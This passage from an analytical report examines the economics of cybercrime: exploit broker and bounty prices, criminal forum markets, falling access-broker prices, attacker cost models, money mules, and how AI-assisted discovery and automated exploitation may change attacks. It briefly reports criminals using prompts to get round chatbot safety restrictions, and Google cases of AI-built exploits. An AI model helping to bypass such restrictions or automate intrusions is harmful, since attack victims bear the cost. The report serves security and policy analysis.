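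Published offers can also be far above what brokers pay. The Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $4 million for a Telegram exploit in March 2025. SecurityWeek reported that in February 2026 the United States sanctioned the firm, which had acquired eight zero-day exploits from an executive at an American defence contractor. Ellis contrasts an advertised maximum of $20 million with the roughly $162,000 per exploit paid in that case. The comparison is unfair in some respects, since the maximum applies only to the most valuable chains and someone selling illegally can't easily seek competing offers. Even so, it is safer to treat these price lists as upper limits. Crowdfense's whole $30 million budget would buy only four iPhone chains at $7 million each.

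### Bounties and the falling value of an unproven report

Software makers also pay for flaws so they can fix them. Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, according to Pesoli and colleagues. The total could have risen because Google paid more per report or because it received more good reports. To earn a bounty, the finder must give the maker enough evidence to act on. The finder accepts less money than a broker might pay, but earns it legally and gets public credit.

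Bounty rates are a poor measure of scarcity because buyers set them and finders don't respond much to them. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,800 months of bounty programmes, which found that higher rewards brought in few additional reports and concluded that most researchers have motives other than money.

The treatment of unproven reports is more revealing, because it suggests that there are now many suspected flaws and little time to check them. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes for software makers, said its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Another platform, Cantina, requires researchers to put down a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam.

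### Inside a criminal market

Criminals who want exploits for mass attacks buy a different product. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) studies a Russian market under the pseudonym RuMarket. Allodi and two colleagues began comparing criminal forums in 2011. They rejected the others because, among other problems, many such forums exist mainly to cheat newcomers. RuMarket enforced its trading rules, and its members sold tools that security companies were seeing in real attacks.

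At first anyone could register on the forum under an invented name. In 2013 Russian authorities arrested a prominent member, and the administrators expelled all inactive members. Allodi's team spent more than six months building a reputation in related forums, without taking part in crimes, and regained access in 2014.

Allodi collected prices for 38 exploit packages. Exploits sold on their own cost about $3,000 on average and $8,000 at most. Exploit kits, which are rented services that attack people's computers as they browse the web, averaged about $700 for three weeks. The number of exploits in a package did not significantly affect its price, but their age did. Sellers identified flaws by their CVE numbers, so every exploit in his data was for a flaw that was already public. Half of those sold individually appeared within 75 days of the flaw's publication, while half of those in kits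 took more than 294 days. Buyers paid extra for exploits for recent flaws, which fewer potential victims would have patched.

He then compared the market with the security company Symantec's records of which flaws attackers were using on a large scale. The odds of large-scale use halved when an exploit's price doubled, and doubled when the number of replies to its advertisement doubled. An exploit with a 20% chance of large-scale use (odds of one to four) would have a 33% chance (odds of one to two) at half the price.

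This is rare evidence of how attackers respond to exploit prices. It doesn't measure the elasticity of attacks used in the previous section, because some buyers of a cheap exploit would otherwise have bought a more expensive one. The relationship may also not be causal, and Allodi's figures cover a single market in the 2010s.

RuMarket's buyers were also in no hurry for new flaws. Typically, six months passed before a new exploit for the same maker's software appeared. More recent evidence suggests that criminals still want old flaws. Trend Micro's *AI時代に古い脆弱性のリスクが増大*, a 2026 analysis of requests on criminal forums, found that 70% of requested exploits were for flaws more than two years old. Almost a third of requested exploits were for flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. An AI system that finds new flaws supplies little of what these buyers want.

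Other criminals do trade in zero-days. The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied advertisements for them from January to October 2026, and Antipov (2026) described the results in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the advertisements and WordPress for 15%, mostly for third-party add-ons. Sellers also offered exploits for payment terminals and network storage devices. Exploits that let an attacker run code remotely made up 34% of the advertisements. Another 27% were for gaining higher privileges on a machine the attacker had already entered, so there is also a market for flaws that help with the later steps of an attack.

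According to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026), 77% of the flaws that cybercriminals put up for sale never received a public description. Either the sellers kept real flaws secret or many of the flaws didn't exist, and BI.ZONE offered no independent confirmation of the sellers' claims. Some deals closed in less than six hours, which at least suggests that buyers were waiting for certain exploits.

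Asking prices for exploits vary enormously. In May 2026 a seller wanted $80,000 for a zero-day in Joomla, a system for running websites (Positive Technologies, *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale*, 2026). Two weeks later another seller asked $11,000, or about $11 a machine, for an exploit that supposedly worked on about 1,000 machines (Positive Technologies, *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access*, 2026). In May 2024 a seller wanted nearly $2 million for an alleged Outlook zero-day (EngineerIT, *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*). Crowdfense offers $300,000 for an Outlook exploit, so the seller was either overpricing it or committing fraud. An analyst at Kaspersky, the company that found the advertisement, told The Iskandarian that the size of the market is hard to estimate because many deals probably take place in private.

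### Why access became cheaper

Criminals who don't want to use an exploit can buy initial access instead. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, which covers the first half of 2026, says the average price of that access fell 69%, from $1,427 to $439. Flashpoint, which sells information about criminal activity, blames an oversupply of automated tools. The report's dates make the drop look like a sudden effect of the latest AI.

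The fall took much longer. Invezz's *ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026) had published the same two figures in February, crediting Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The higher price was from the start of 2023 and the lower one from the start of 2026, so the average fell by about a third a year. SANS, a security training organisation, gives Chainalysis's average for 2025 as about $671, so roughly three-quarters of the fall had happened by then. The average price of access reached $439 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so models of that class can't have caused the fall.

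Earlier AI tools may have contributed. Flashpoint's analysts say criminals use automated tools to choose targets, tailor messages and try stolen passwords on many company login pages. These tools make breaking in easier but don't find new flaws. Rapid7, another security company, studied six months of advertisements on five forums and found that brokers most often sold access through remote desktop and VPN services, which employees use to log in from elsewhere. A stolen password is often enough to get in through these services.

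Flashpoint counted about 1.7 billion stolen credentials and related items, taken from 7.4 million infected machines, in the first half of 2026 (Millares, 2026). Stolen credentials are cheap in bulk, largely because few criminals can turn them into money. Access to a particular person's account costs far more. According to a March 2025 US indictment cited by Ellis, the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

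Sales of access appear to have risen as the price fell, which points to greater supply rather than weaker demand alone. Demand may also have weakened, because a foothold is worth less to a gang when fewer victims pay ransoms. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis's estimate that ransom revenue fell by 8% in 2025, to $820 million, as the share of victims who paid dropped sharply. But according to The Record, Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to access brokers, the same as in previous years. That sum buys just over three times as many footholds at $439 each as at $1,427. The inference is only moderately strong, because Chainalysis expects to trace more payments later and the average price may not match what those buyers paid.

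Evidence from early 2026 also counts against weak demand as the explanation. TechRadar's *Ransomware groups grow revenue by almost 40% in Q1 2026* reports Rapid7's estimate that ransomware groups made $529 million that quarter. This is nearly two-thirds of Chainalysis's figure for all of 2025, so the two companies are clearly measuring different things. Still, neither figure suggests a collapse in demand large enough to explain a 69% fall in price.

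A change in what brokers were selling may explain much of the fall in prices. The Record attributes the price data to Darkweb IQ, a company that described an "oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory", meaning footholds that are hard to use. Suppose brokers sell 20 good footholds at $5,000 and 80 poor ones at $500, for an average of $1,400. If they add 400 more poor ones at $500, the average drops to $680, even though no foothold has become cheaper.

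Rapid7's figures support this possibility. On the five forums it studied, asking prices had risen significantly from the previous year, as had the size of the companies to which access was sold, and nearly a third of the offers included an administrator's control over the network. In an earlier Rapid7 study, reported by Security Informed, the average price was just over $2,700, although nearly 40% of offers were between $500 and $1,000. Useful access to large companies may well have stayed scarce, or become scarcer, while poor access became plentiful. The supply also seems to be growing more slowly. CNews' *«Дыры» в ИТ-системах российских компаний все чаще выставляют на продажу* (2026) reports that offers of access to Russian companies rose by 20% in the first seven months of 2026, noticeably more slowly than before.

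Bought access is a small expense for ransomware gangs as a whole. The $14 million in access purchases that Chainalysis traced is less than 2% of the $820 million it estimated in ransoms. It would be a somewhat larger share of the gangs' costs, and some gangs break in themselves instead of buying access, but even free access would save the buyers little.

### Are exploits becoming ordinary goods?

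Some people in the industry expect AI to turn exploits into a commodity, an interchangeable good that many sellers supply at close to cost. There is good evidence of this at the cheap end of the market. Ellis cites an AI system that reproduced known flaws from 2024 and 2025 in 51% of attempts, at a cost of $2.77 per flaw. Sellers who charge thousands of dollars for basic exploits for such flaws now compete with a much cheaper alternative.

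Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that a flaw only one party can find becomes more valuable by comparison as public models find others. If a public model finds a flaw for one user, it can find it for every other user, including defenders, so that flaw is soon worth almost nothing. He notes that the top broker offer rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and is now between $7 million and $9 million, even though automatic tools improved throughout. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws that others miss.

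His explanation of why exclusive flaws are valuable is convincing, but the prices he cites don't show the effect of the latest models. The $7 million and $9 million offers come from Crowdfense's 2024 programme, two years before Mythos Preview. Prices also didn't rise for every type of exploit. Crowdfense offers $1 million for a zero-click attack on Windows, the same as Zerodium's last known offer. Industry sources quoted by Pesoli and colleagues attribute the rises to better defences, which make exploits slower and harder to build.

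The number of zero-days used in attacks is consistent with that account. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year seen over the previous four years. If easier discovery had greatly increased the supply of zero-days before 2026, attackers would probably have used more of them. But the count excludes undetected attacks and ends before the steepest fall in discovery costs. A late-2026 offer for an iPhone exploit chain would be much better evidence than anything in Vlcek's series.

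d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, argues that even exclusive exploits are changing. She works for Margin Research, a company in the offensive security business. A "half-day" is a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about, in software that AI models examine so heavily that a buyer must assume someone else will soon find it. The buyer also runs a greater risk that a rival already has the same exploit, or that it became known to whoever runs the AI tool used to find it. She doesn't conclude that half-days are worthless, but expects the market to swing between shortage and glut.

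The price of an exploit can fall because it stops working sooner, without access becoming any cheaper. Suppose an intelligence agency will pay $1 million for each year of access to a type of phone. It would pay up to $5 million for an exploit that lasts five years, and up to $500,000 for one that lasts six months. The price per exploit has fallen by 90%, but the agency now needs ten exploits to cover five years and still pays $1 million a year. Someone who looked only at the price per exploit, or only at the number sold, would wrongly conclude that the supply of access had grown greatly.

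The evidence that exploits already expire sooner is mixed. Google's AI system Big Sleep found a flaw in the database software SQLite. Google's threat analysts say attackers were preparing to use it, but the fix came before the attack. Ellis calls this the first public case of its kind, but notes that a manufacturer that finds a flaw five days earlier may still need six weeks to get the fix to users.

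An early expiry date matters most to buyers who need to stay hidden for years. Extortionists can use a new flaw against many companies within weeks, as the Cl0p group did with Oracle's software, and the buyers in Allodi's market shared old exploits with anyone who could pay. Criminals care more about whether a new exploit costs less than the access they can already buy. A gang that attacks fifty companies a year might consider an $80,000 zero-day, the asking price of the Joomla exploit. At Darkweb IQ's average of $439 per company, access to all fifty would cost about $22,000, so the zero-day's price would have to fall by nearly three-quarters to compete. At Rapid7's average of $2,700, access would cost $135,000, and the zero-day is already cheaper. But with the zero-day, the gang would still have to find the vulnerable companies and break in, which an access broker has already done.

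## The cost of carrying out an attack, and the easier routes in

A gang pays for an exploit once but has to repeat most of the other work of an attack for every victim. Research on attackers, much of it older than today's AI models, suggests that this repeated work usually limits criminals more than a shortage of flaws does.

### Why attacks have to pay on average

Most internet users come through each year unharmed, even though security engineers traditionally assume that an attacker will keep trying until something works and that a system is therefore only as safe as its weakest point. Florêncio and Herley thought this assumption couldn't be right for ordinary people. They argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that someone who attacks a whole population needs the campaign to make money overall, so a few profitable targets aren't enough if the attacker loses more on everyone else.

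They give the example of an attacker who guesses bank passwords from the names of people's dogs. This would occasionally work, but finding a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts are worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding each name takes $2 worth of time, and that one name in a thousand opens an account worth $500 to the attacker. A million names would cost $2 million and bring in $500,000. The thousand people with weak passwords are safe because the attacker can't pick them out from the other 999,000. If a program could find each name for ten cents, the attacker would make a profit of $400,000. These people's safety depends on the cost of finding names, and AI is making many tedious tasks like this cheap.

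Herley developed the argument in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. The internet then had about two billion users, so even two million attackers would have had a thousand users each, and few people could expect a determined attacker's full attention. He divided attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. An attack is scalable if:

C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

A scalable attack, such as spam, costs far less than twice as much when it targets twice as many people. The cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to the number of targets, because each one takes some work, such as finding out where a person went to school in order to answer a security question. Herley argued that most types of attack are non-scalable, although the scalable ones are what people see every day. An attack on millions of people can't be discreet, so it alerts defenders and shows rival attackers what works.

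Attackers who put work into each target reach far fewer people, so they need targets worth much more than average. They also have to recognise those targets from outside, as Herley pointed out in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*.

A ransomware attack starts with scanning, which scales easily because scanning two million machines takes little more effort than scanning one million. An affiliate then has to work through one network at a time. Cheaper discovery lowers the fixed cost of scanning but doesn't reduce the hours the affiliate spends on each victim.

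### Choosing whom to attack

Herley's model of target selection also shows what happens when good targets are rare. He calls a target viable if the attack would work and would also yield money the attacker can keep. Wealth alone doesn't make someone viable. Everyone knows who the richest people in the world are, but few criminals have a way of taking their money. The attacker's expected profit is:

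profit = N × (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C)

N is the number of people in the population, and d is the share who are viable. The attacker attacks a share tp of the viable people and, by mistake, a share fp of the others. G is the net gain from a success, and C is the cost of a failed attempt.

The attacker ranks people by outward signs, such as their job or address, and decides how far down the list to go. Going further reaches more viable targets but adds failures at an increasing rate. The attacker profits most by stopping where the next few failures would cost as much as the next few successes would bring in.

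In Herley's main example, a success earns nine times what a failure costs. Given a random viable person and a random non-viable one, the attacker would rank the viable one higher 90% of the time. The table applies his percentages to a million people, at an assumed cost of $100 per failure.

| | 1 in 10 people viable | 1 in 100 people viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of them attacked | 81.8% | 34% |
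| Victims | 81,800 | 3,400 |
| Failed attempts | about 164,000 | about 13,000 |
| Profit | $57 million | $1.8 million |

With a tenth as many viable people, the attacker finds only a twenty-fourth as many victims and makes about a thirtieth of the profit. Most of the viable people in the second column escape because they are too hard to tell apart from everyone else.

This matters for cheap discovery because many newly found flaws will be in programs with few users. Herley calculated that if each of 20 attacks works on a different twentieth of the viable people in the second column, the attacker reaches about 2% of them instead of 34%. By this reasoning, twenty small flaws are worth far less to a criminal than one large flaw that exposes the same number of people.

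The result applies less well to software than to people. An attacker can often tell from a scan whether a machine runs a vulnerable version, so they have little need to guess whether the exploit will work. The scan doesn't show whether the owner has anything worth stealing or would pay a ransom.

AI could reduce that uncertainty too. Suppose a success earns ten times the cost of a failure and one person in a thousand is viable. On Herley's curves, an attacker whose ranking is right 90% of the time attacks about 5% of the viable people. At 99% accuracy, the attacker reaches 59% of them, which means more than eleven times as many victims with no fall in costs. Herley doubted that attackers could become this accurate when victims are rare, because they would need hundreds of past victims to learn from. That objection was strong in 2012, but it is weaker now that a general-purpose language model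 can find valuable secrets in a stranger's emails, as in the Enron test, without first studying past victims.

### Old exploits that still work

If attackers wanted new flaws badly, they would replace their exploits often. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, tested whether they do. The model describes criminals who attack large numbers of machines and don't much care which. Building an exploit has a large upfront cost, and the income from it shrinks as owners update their machines:

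income at time t = r × N × θ × e^(−λt)

Here N is the number of machines, θ the share that have the flaw, λ the rate at which owners fix it, and r the income from each machine still exposed. A criminal who wants to avoid unnecessary work keeps using the old exploit until the income from it has fallen enough to make building a new one worthwhile.

The benefit of another exploit depends on how many more machines it lets the attacker reach. Suppose a criminal's exploit works on 100,000 machines that all run the same version of a program. A second flaw in that version adds almost nothing because it exposes the same machines, while a flaw in a different program could add 30,000 machines that the first exploit doesn't reach. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones.

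The researchers tested this on Symantec's records from more than a million computers, covering up to three years for each. They matched every recorded attack to the flaw it targeted and compared pairs of attacks on the same machine, about 2.3 million observations. When two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. A second attack became more likely to target a new flaw than the old one only after roughly 800 days. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier paper from the same project, put the typical life of an exploit at two years.

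In one clear exception to the rule of one flaw per version, attackers made heavy use of two flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The exploits were unreliable, so a second one was worth having, and it took almost no work to build because its code was little more than a rearrangement of the first one's. Allodi and colleagues count this in favour of their theory, since it is what a work-averse attacker would do. The case also suggests how attackers' behaviour may change as AI makes exploits easy to build. In their model, an attacker who can build exploits without effort has no reason to wait before adding another.

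Even free exploits add few victims if they work only on machines the attacker can already enter. A zero-day is more useful because it also works on fully updated machines. The study covers flaws that were already public, so it provides little evidence about how much mass attackers would want zero-days if they were cheap.

The data are also old, since the researchers extracted them in 2013, and their most detailed regression explains only about 13% of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit. A more serious difficulty is that criminals may have reused exploits because only a handful of people could write good ones, and everyone else had to make do with what those people had time to produce. In that case criminals were short of exploits after all, and AI would relieve the shortage. Allodi and colleagues think this unlikely because several sellers competed in the criminal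 markets, so buyers had a choice of exploits and still kept using old ones. But they acknowledge that their data can't settle the matter.

### Getting in without a new flaw

The main alternatives to a new flaw are n-days (flaws that are already publicly known), stolen passwords and deception. N-days stay useful for a long time because many machines are updated slowly. Research cited by Allodi and colleagues found that it can take more than six months for 90% of vulnerable machines to be up to date. Criminals often try passwords stolen from one service on many others, a practice called credential stuffing. Deception includes phishing, which uses fake messages and login pages, and phone calls to the help desk.

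In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, a response to Mythos Preview, Saxe argues that attackers want particular outcomes and take the easiest way to get them. Most can already get what they want through phishing, credential stuffing and known flaws, he says, so a tool that finds new flaws doesn't remove an obstacle for them. Convincing chatbots, cloned voices and faked videos have been cheap and easy to use for some time. If capability alone produced attacks, these tools should have caused an enormous surge in fraud, but in his view attackers have adopted them only gradually. He expects attackers to adopt new exploits even more slowly, because using one on a real target takes more skill and infrastructure than adding a chatbot to a phishing business.

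A reader replied that losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose fivefold, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. This makes Saxe's comparison less reassuring than he intended. But it doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the growth began well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and reported losses also depend on how many victims file complaints.

Saxe's more basic claim, that most attackers aren't waiting for new flaws, has better support. Symantec's records show attackers reusing old exploits, and people on criminal forums ask for old flaws. The best evidence against the claim comes from ransomware. According to VulnCheck, 56.4% of the flaws linked to ransomware in 2025 first became known because someone was already using them in zero-day attacks. Ransomware gangs evidently benefit a great deal from flaws that were recently secret.

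The figure counts flaws rather than attacks and leaves out break-ins with stolen passwords, so it isn't the share of ransomware attacks that use zero-days. The gangs also weren't necessarily the first to exploit these flaws. A spy agency might use a flaw secretly, the software's maker might then discover and fix it, and a gang might start exploiting it a week later on machines that nobody had updated. This would explain how more than half of the flaws linked to ransomware could begin as zero-days when Google linked so few of that year's zero-days to financially motivated groups.

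If many gangs depend on flaws that others have discovered, cheaper discovery could help even those that never search for flaws themselves. More flaws would become public, and some machines would remain exposed for a time after each one did. How much the gangs gained would depend on whether the new flaws let them into companies they couldn't already enter.

Saxe leaves open the possibility that some attackers will benefit from easier discovery of flaws. He wants analysts to ask which groups are held back by a shortage of flaws, and what those groups would do if they had more. The Cl0p extortionists are an obvious candidate, since their 2025 campaign relied on a zero-day.

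### What criminals were doing with AI before 2026

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines what criminals say about AI, using CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. A keyword search produced 97,895 discussions that started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers read and classified 3,203 of these: 300 chosen at random across forums and dates, another 300 chosen to cover the range of topics, and 2,603 that a language model had flagged as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

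The random samples were essential. The flagged discussions were longer and more obviously about AI, but alone they would have been "wholly misleading" because they missed the most common uses of AI.

Forum members used chatbots to generate text for spam websites that earn advertising money, run social media bots and help romance scammers write to their victims. These businesses were already heavily automated and earned little from each page or message. Chatbots also saved time for people who could already program, by explaining error messages or writing routine code. Beginners gained much less, because they couldn't spot mistakes in the code and could already get ready-made scripts from other members. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability.

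They also found much excitement about "Dark AI", meaning chatbots sold as free of safety restrictions, but no sign of success with it. Some members tried to use prompts to get around the restrictions on mainstream models. By late 2024 many were frustrated, because successful tricks usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that these restrictions do some good even though determined people can get around them, since a criminal can't easily build a large operation on a method that keeps breaking.

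They think the effect was limited because programming was rarely what held these businesses back. Running a criminal service mostly involves administration, dealing with customers and moving money, and they found no market on the forums for AI agents that would do this work.

Anyone could join the forums in the study, so it gives little evidence about closed groups or the most capable gangs. Its data end four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. People with a profitable new method also have good reason not to post about it. The researchers reply that if AI had brought large gains, somebody would have started selling tools or guides to others. That is persuasive for methods that thousands of people could use, but less so for a single valuable exploit held by a small group, because the exploit would lose its value if others had it.

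The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* includes the message "don't panic yet" for industry. The researchers were more worried about companies adopting poorly secured AI systems, which would give unskilled criminals another easy way in. They also noticed that forum members feared losing legitimate programming jobs to AI. If many do, more skilled people may be willing to work for criminals, and for less money. This would lower the cost of attacks even if no criminal used an AI model.

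### AI that builds and launches exploits

Google reported two cases in 2026 that go beyond anything in the forum study. In May, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit and planned to use it on a large scale. Google found the exploit first and says this "may have prevented" the campaign.

AI seems to have given these attackers something they lacked. A group that plans a mass campaign presumably believes it can use the access it gains, so it may have lacked a flaw to exploit rather than staff. This is hard to reconcile with the view that cheap discovery is irrelevant to attackers, but it is only one group, and its plan apparently never got far enough for other costs to matter.

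The second report came in November. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that the framework worked from fixes that software makers had already published and needed no human involvement. It therefore didn't have to discover anything secret, and it automated what criminals had long done by hand. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacks were real and that both state-backed groups and criminals are increasingly using AI, including systems in which several agents share the work of an intrusion.

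Google attributed the operation to Russian-speaking hackers and called it the first fully automated cyberattack. But Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the tools traded stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces. Those traces would be unacceptable to a spy who hopes to stay in a network for years, but an extortionist who needs only a few hours might accept them, particularly at a company where nobody monitors the network at night.

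Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes the company's AI security products alongside its warning. Even so, the November case is a real change from the end of 2025, when the forum researchers found almost no discussion of agents running criminal operations. It matters more for most criminals than the May case because they already rely on published flaws. Faster exploitation leaves owners less time to install a fix, and automation lets an attacker try many more flaws without hiring anyone.

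### When labour stops being the limit

How much a gang gains from this depends on which hours AI saves. If the earlier gang, which can handle fifty victims a year, has five members who each work 2,000 hours a year, each victim takes 200 hours. That might be 20 hours to get in, 120 to move through the network and copy data, and 60 for negotiation and everything afterwards.

If AI takes over the whole first stage, each victim takes 180 hours, and the gang can handle about 56 victims instead of 50. If AI also takes over the work inside the network, each victim takes 60 hours, and the same five people can handle about 167, although they would still have to collect and launder three times as many ransoms. By the cost-share rule, a given percentage saving matters most in the stage that takes the most time, which for this gang is the work inside the victim's network. The independent test of Mythos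 Preview on poorly defended networks suggests that this work is becoming easier to automate.

Making flaws easier to find adds little harm when attackers can already get into more worthwhile organisations than they have time to exploit. This appears to have been true of many ransomware affiliates and most criminals on open forums, at least until the end of 2025. It isn't true of attackers who have spare staff or good automation and lack only a way into the victims they want.

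Better defences can leave attackers limited by the number of easy targets rather than by time. Suppose a gang can enter 500 suitable companies with stolen passwords or old flaws but has time for only 50. A new flaw that exposes another 500 would hardly matter to it. If most of the first 500 then install fixes promptly and adopt logins that a stolen password can't open, the gang may be left with 20 easy targets and time for 30 more. Total harm would fall if nothing else changed, but a new flaw could now bring the gang back up to 50 victims. The more thoroughly companies close the easy routes, the more the remaining harm depends on how easily attackers can find new ones.

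## Turning access into money

A new flaw that brings a gang back up to fifty victims a year is worth having only if the gang can collect money from them and keep it. In some kinds of online crime, criminals have had far more access than they could turn into money, and the amount they could cash out limited losses. In other kinds, criminals can make money from a flaw almost at once.

### Why stolen bank passwords are cheap

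A thief with someone's bank password can order a transfer, but the bank can usually reverse it. In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it within two days of noticing. The bank must cover the rest.

In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley infer from this rule that it must be difficult to use a password alone to send money in a way that nobody can reverse or trace. If it were easy, dishonest customers would move their savings to a second account of their own, claim fraud and have the bank repay them, yet banks offer the guarantee and stay in business.

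Irreversible transfers, such as a Western Union payment abroad, generally require someone to appear in person and sign. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, often through ads for work-from-home jobs. In an example from Florêncio and Herley's *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 to the thief. When the victim complains, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule's account, so the victim loses nothing and the mule loses $8,100. If the mule can't pay, a bank bears the loss.

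Mules don't last long, because banks freeze accounts that receive stolen money. The journalist Brian Krebs, who had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang. Passwords are much easier to get. Torpig, a single network of infected computers, collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days. At that rate, and with one transfer per mule, its owners would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use them all. The network equipment maker Cisco estimated in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every one that the available mules could handle.

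So the most a gang can steal this way is roughly:

number of mules × transfers per mule × amount per transfer

A gang with 100 mules who each make one transfer of $9,000 can take $900,000, whether it has 10,000 passwords or 10 million. More passwords would let it choose accounts with more money, but that helps little. Thieves preferred to keep each transfer just under $10,000 because US banks must report cash transactions above that amount, so an account with $200,000 was hardly more useful than one with $10,000.

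This would explain why stolen passwords sold for 5% or less of the balance they unlocked. Sellers who could empty the accounts themselves would have done so instead of giving up at least 95% of the money. Florêncio and Herley had earlier proposed that the markets were so full of cheats that buyers wouldn't pay much for anything. Both explanations could be true, so the low price doesn't prove there was a mule shortage.

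Thieves' choice of targets is better evidence. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal, which handled $12 billion of transactions that year. The four largest US investment firms together managed more than $4.7 trillion but attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks. PayPal was designed to let strangers send each other money, whereas people rarely move money out of a retirement fund.

Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small reduction in password theft wouldn't reduce fraud at all, because thieves already had far more passwords than they used. By the same reasoning, a tool that made passwords easier to steal wouldn't have increased fraud.

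Florêncio and Herley's claim about who loses is weaker. In *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, the blogger jabenninghoff reports Krebs's objection that small and medium-sized businesses are liable for their own losses and had lost a great deal. Regulation E protects only consumers. Florêncio and Herley did discuss businesses, listing five thefts totalling about $5 million, of which banks had blocked or reversed about $4 million. Jabenninghoff complained that they had picked cases in which reversal worked, but even in those cases about $1 million was not recovered.

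Their estimate for all small businesses also looks low. They assumed that thieves robbed 1% of the 1.25 million American firms with 10 to 1,000 employees and took $10,000 from each, for a total of $125 million. But the thieves in their five examples tried to take $1 million on average, a hundred times as much. Large thefts are more likely to make the news, so the true average was probably well below $1 million, but it could easily have been above $10,000.

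The objection matters for estimating harm, but it doesn't refute the argument about mules. Taking $1 million from a company requires more than a hundred transfers of just under $10,000.

### The banks behind spam

The people who sold counterfeit drugs and pirated software through spam had willing customers, who usually paid by card, so the sellers needed a bank that would accept card payments for them. In 2011 American researchers bought goods advertised in spam and worked with the company that issued their cards to see which banks received the money. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

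The researchers suggested that pressuring those banks would hurt spammers more than blocking their websites. A seller could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars. Finding a new bank took weeks, and a seller who lost an account could also lose the money in it. Banks that accepted such risky sellers commonly held back 10% of each seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines.

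Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and the owners of counterfeited brands began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which could fine the banks. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 sales operations over two years and completed 429 purchases. Each time an operation stopped using one of its merchant accounts, the researchers checked what happened to the next order they placed with it.

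| Next order after an account went out of use | No known complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints drove sellers away from their banks, but the overall share who stopped selling hardly changed. Among software sellers, 38% made no further sales after a complaint, compared with 18% otherwise. Among drug sellers, the figures were 13% and 18%. These percentages come from very few accounts, but the sellers' messages to each other are consistent with this difference. A large software company had complained about every new account the pirates opened, and one forum member reported that all the programmes selling pirated software had closed.

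Drug sellers were more numerous and earned more, and nobody pursued them as thoroughly. They adapted by telephoning new customers or demanding identity documents to keep out investigators. They lost sales as a result, and one marketer said only about 10% of orders were now going through. They also disguised drug sales as sales of groceries or cosmetics. The share of drug transactions with a false description rose from roughly 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in 2012.

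By the time of McCoy's later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, dishonest payment companies were sharing blacklists to filter out test purchases. This kind of limit lasts only while someone enforces it, and criminals who earn enough can afford to work around it.

Some sellers who could no longer take card payments tried Bitcoin, by all accounts without success. A customer who wants cheap pills and can't pay by card will buy them elsewhere.

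### How ransomware got round the banks

A company whose files are locked can't go elsewhere, so it will learn to buy cryptocurrency if it must. It also sends the money itself, in a form that no bank can reverse, so the gang doesn't need a money mule to receive it.

*Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for the British defence think tank RUSI, treats cryptocurrency as one of several business changes that made ransomware so profitable in the late 2010s. The technology was mostly old and shared many elements with banking malware that had existed for nearly a decade. But gangs had switched from targeting individuals to targeting organisations, which could pay far more. They ran each attack by hand so they could choose which data to steal and tailor the ransom to the victim. They also divided the work among specialists, and some were organised much like ordinary companies.

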